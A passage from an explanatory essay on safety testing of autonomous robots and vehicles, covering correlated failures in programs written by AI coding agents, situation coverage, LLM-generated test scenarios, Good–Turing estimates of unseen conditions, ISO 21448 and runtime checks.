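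In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common fault was a geometrical shortcut that many of the agents took. Having the programs vote in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, so a second opinion can help even when it isn't independent.

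In both experiments, all the authors did the same task from the same specification. An analyst who lists road surfaces has a different task from the designer, and the York reply relies on that difference. So the experiments don't refute the reply, but they do show that giving the work to different people or different models isn't enough. Neither experiment measured how much a different task helps.

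### Making the lists more independent

Knight and Leveson doubted that chance alone would produce enough diversity. They pointed to hardware designers, who look for ways duplicate parts could fail together, then change the design to prevent it.

Testers could look for sources that the design and the list of situations share. An obvious one is the ODD. If the designers build the robot from it and the analysts take their axes from it, any condition it omits will be missing from both the design and the list. The simulator is another, because analysts may be tempted to copy the weather axis from its menu of weather settings. They could avoid both problems by visiting the place where the robot will work and writing their list before they read the ODD or open the simulator. They could also ask people who know the place from other work, such as the crews who clear its roads in winter.

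Changing only the form of a document does little to remove misunderstandings. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment that used three specifications, each in a different specification language. One person had written all three, so any of their misunderstandings could have gone into each one.

### Checking one list against another

Alexander and colleagues advise using situation coverage alongside other criteria. This can reveal situations that either the analysts or the programmers overlooked. Suppose a programmer wrote code for gravel, but the analysts left gravel off the surface axis. The tests reach every cell but only three of the four branches, and a tester who asks why the gravel branch never ran will find the missing value. Conversely, a crash in a "snow" cell can reveal that the programmers wrote nothing for snow. If both groups overlooked snow, both coverage scores can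 be 100% without any test in snow.

A team gets this benefit only if it measures both component coverage and situation coverage. Proma and colleagues assumed that component coverage was sufficient, although they call achieving it "a significant challenge". That was reasonable for a first test of the method. Before deploying the drone, a team would have to show that this was true, and it would do better to compare the two sets of results than to treat one as finished before starting the other.

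Even combined, several kinds of coverage provide only part of the evidence for safety. Alexander and colleagues say that testing alone can't support a claim that software fails dangerously less than once in 10,000 hours, though it can contribute to stronger claims when combined with other evidence. They left it to later research to determine how much situation coverage adds to a mature process that already measures coverage of requirements and code.

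### Can language models supply what people forgot?

A language model is trained on text about far more places than any analyst has visited, so it might suggest snow when the analysts don't. Hodge and colleagues built the laptop system in which one model proposes scenarios and another criticises them, and in October 2026 they reported trying it on a simulated robot. The robot has to visit numbered tiles around the wall of a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles. It learned to navigate by trial and error.

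The model that proposes scenarios writes four at a time and revises them after the criticism. The simulator then runs each scenario. If the robot does badly, for instance by finishing no more than 45 of 50 runs, the program prompts the model for similar scenarios. Otherwise, it prompts the model for something new.

Hodge and colleagues compared this system with two random generators, one that placed 1 to 10 obstacles and one that placed 5 to 10. Each of the three produced 512 scenarios, and the robot tried every scenario 50 times, for 25,600 runs per generator. The robot succeeded in 82.0% and 79.6% of the runs with random scenarios, but it succeeded less often and hit more obstacles in the scenarios written by the models. In one of the hardest, a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point led to 144 collisions in 50 runs.

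The models' scenarios were harder partly because they usually contained 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the most the rules allowed. Some broke the rules by including more than 10 obstacles. A random generator that always used 10 obstacles and 20 tiles would have been a fairer comparison. The models also covered less of the room than the random generators did, and tended to arrange obstacles in patterns such as circles, arcs and blocking lines. Hodge and colleagues recommend using the models to supplement random tests.

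The scenario format matters more for the missing-axis problem than the success rate does. Each scenario consists of a name, a description, a starting position, a list of tiles and a list of obstacles with their positions and sizes. The environment description given to the models fixes obstacles in place and limits their size to between 1 and 3. If a model added a new field, such as "floor: wet", the checking program would treat it as an error.

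The models can put obstacles in places nobody had considered, but they can't introduce a wet floor, a moving obstacle or a person. When Hodge and colleagues removed the description of the environment as an experiment, the model made obstacles of size 4, which broke a limit but were still only bigger obstacles. The researchers say the format could include weather and moving objects, but somebody would have to add them to both the format and the simulator.

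A better way to look for missing axes would be to use a model before anyone fixes the format. Given a description of the place, but not the requirements or the code, the model could list features that might affect the robot, and engineers would decide which to add. Researchers could test this by removing known hazards from a list and counting how many the model recovers.

Hodge and colleagues expect that using several models would increase variety. Ron and colleagues' results suggest the gain may be smaller than it looks, because programs written by different companies' agents often failed on exactly the same inputs. But writing code differs from listing hazards, so models might overlap more or less when they propose features.

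### Estimating how much is still unseen

A team that records what its vehicles meet can estimate how much it hasn't seen yet, even if it has no idea what that is. The Good–Turing rule, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes, needs only two numbers:

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ f₁ ÷ n

Here n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds of situation that have appeared exactly once. If a fleet has recorded 1,000 independent observations and 12 kinds have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is about 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

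Each of the 1,000 observations would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 999 if its kind appeared just once. That is true of 12 observations, so 1.2% of the 1,000 would have been new.

The mathematics is nearly as short. If kind i has probability pᵢ, the average value of f₁ ÷ n is

the sum over all kinds of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

and the average chance that the next observation is new is

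the sum over all kinds of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The two differ only by a factor of 1 − pᵢ in each term, which is close to 1 for rare kinds. Common kinds hardly matter because they have almost certainly appeared already.

Böhme applied the rule to software testing in *STADS* (2018), which treats kinds of program behaviour as species and testing as a search for new ones. The rule estimates the chance that the next test input will reveal a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no test has exposed an error so far, this estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes one, because an error would be a new species.

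*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) calculates how many recorded scenarios a team needs to be confident of having seen every category above a chosen frequency. A category that makes up 1 in 1,000 scenarios has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 3,000 independent observations (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If there are several such categories, the team needs more observations to be equally confident of having seen them all.

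Good–Turing estimates depend on assumptions that a vehicle fleet can easily break:

- The observations must be independent. If one car records 200 observations during a single snowy afternoon, snow counts as a common kind, although the fleet has met it only once.
- Future conditions must resemble the past ones. A thousand observations from July say very little about January.
- Somebody, or some program, has to recognise a new kind. If the classifier labels snow "dry", snow will never count as new.
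- The result depends on how finely the team divides the kinds. If every surface goes under "road", there may be no kinds left that appeared only once.

In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show how much the last of these matters. They extend the rule to kinds of situation seen fewer than a chosen number of times, and prove that merging categories can only make the gap look smaller. Using finely divided data from wearable sensors, they estimate that about 95% of what the system will meet belongs to kinds seen fewer than five times. They did not test the method on vehicles.

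The estimate also doesn't measure how dangerous the unseen kinds are. The unseen 1.2% might be something minor, like unusual hats, or something dangerous, like snow. If every kind had appeared at least twice, the estimate would be zero, even though kinds that turn up once in a million observations would probably still be missing.

### Known and unknown hazards in safety standards

ISO 21448 is an international standard for hazards that arise because a road vehicle's intended behaviour isn't good enough for the circumstances, even if nothing breaks. As Hodge and colleagues explain, it classifies scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For the courier robot, the four areas might look like this:

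| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A wet road, where tests show that the robot stops in time | Snow, after a test has shown that the robot slides |
| Unknown | Confetti on the road, which nobody has considered and the robot crosses without trouble | Snow, before anybody has thought of it |

Engineers try to find unknown hazards and then make them safe, for example by adding a component or keeping the robot indoors when it snows. Situation coverage can help find these hazards, especially when they come from a combination of listed features. But the coverage percentage doesn't measure how many hazards remain unknown.

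The standard provides a starting list of scenario factors. According to *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), it recommends more exploratory analysis when engineers don't understand well enough how the system interacts with its surroundings. A standard list is a sensible safeguard against forgetting ordinary things, but if the designers and the analysts both consider only what is on it, it becomes another source of shared mistakes.

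*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding and fixing hazards one by one may not be enough. A car with 10 unknown hazards, each occurring once in a million kilometres, would meet a hazard about once in 100,000 kilometres. So would a car with 100,000 unknown hazards, each occurring once in 10 billion kilometres. Fixing one hazard would reduce the first car's risk by 10%, but the second car's by only 0.001%. If real hazards are more like the second car's, a company might never be able to afford to find enough of them before launch. The standard therefore includes monitoring after the vehicles are on the road.

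York researchers have also written general guidance called Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE). One of its activities is to check whether the test cases "sufficiently cover the range of potential operating scenarios". Proma and colleagues designed SCALOFT to help with this check. Hodge and colleagues say that SACE encourages simulation and scenario coverage but gives little guidance on how to do them.

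To answer the SACE question, a team that reports 100% coverage of 32 cells also has to explain why it chose those five axes, what it left out, and why it is safe not to test the drone in, say, dust. The team might explain that the operators will ground the drone whenever dust exceeds a measured limit. An assessor can check that explanation in a way that a percentage alone doesn't allow.

### Noticing an untested situation during operation

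If testers can't find every hazard in advance, a vehicle may meet conditions that its systems can't handle. In an ordinary car, the human driver then takes over. According to *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, a highly automated vehicle must itself detect when it has left its ODD or entered a situation that its tests didn't cover.

The courier robot doesn't always have to recognise what is wrong. Suppose it brakes gently every few hundred metres and compares how quickly it slows with the expected rate for the surface detected by its camera. On snow that has been labelled "dry", it would slow down less than expected, and could then reduce its speed without having any concept of snow. The same check would catch spilt oil or wet leaves, even if nobody had listed either.

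Pal and colleagues describe other checks, which score each input by how much it differs from the training data. These checks work on one input at a time during operation, so they complement an estimate of how much the developers have yet to see. However, they can miss dangerous inputs that resemble the training data, and the unusual inputs they flag may be harmless.

The robot in the study by Hodge and colleagues has no such check, so it can't tell when obstacles have boxed it in and keeps trying until its time runs out or it pushes an obstacle aside.

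A check during operation can also come too late. The courier in the 2015 story was on a cleared road until it swerved onto the verge, so a gentle braking test a minute earlier would have found plenty of grip. No check can help with something the sensors can't detect, such as the sheet of glass in the hallway.
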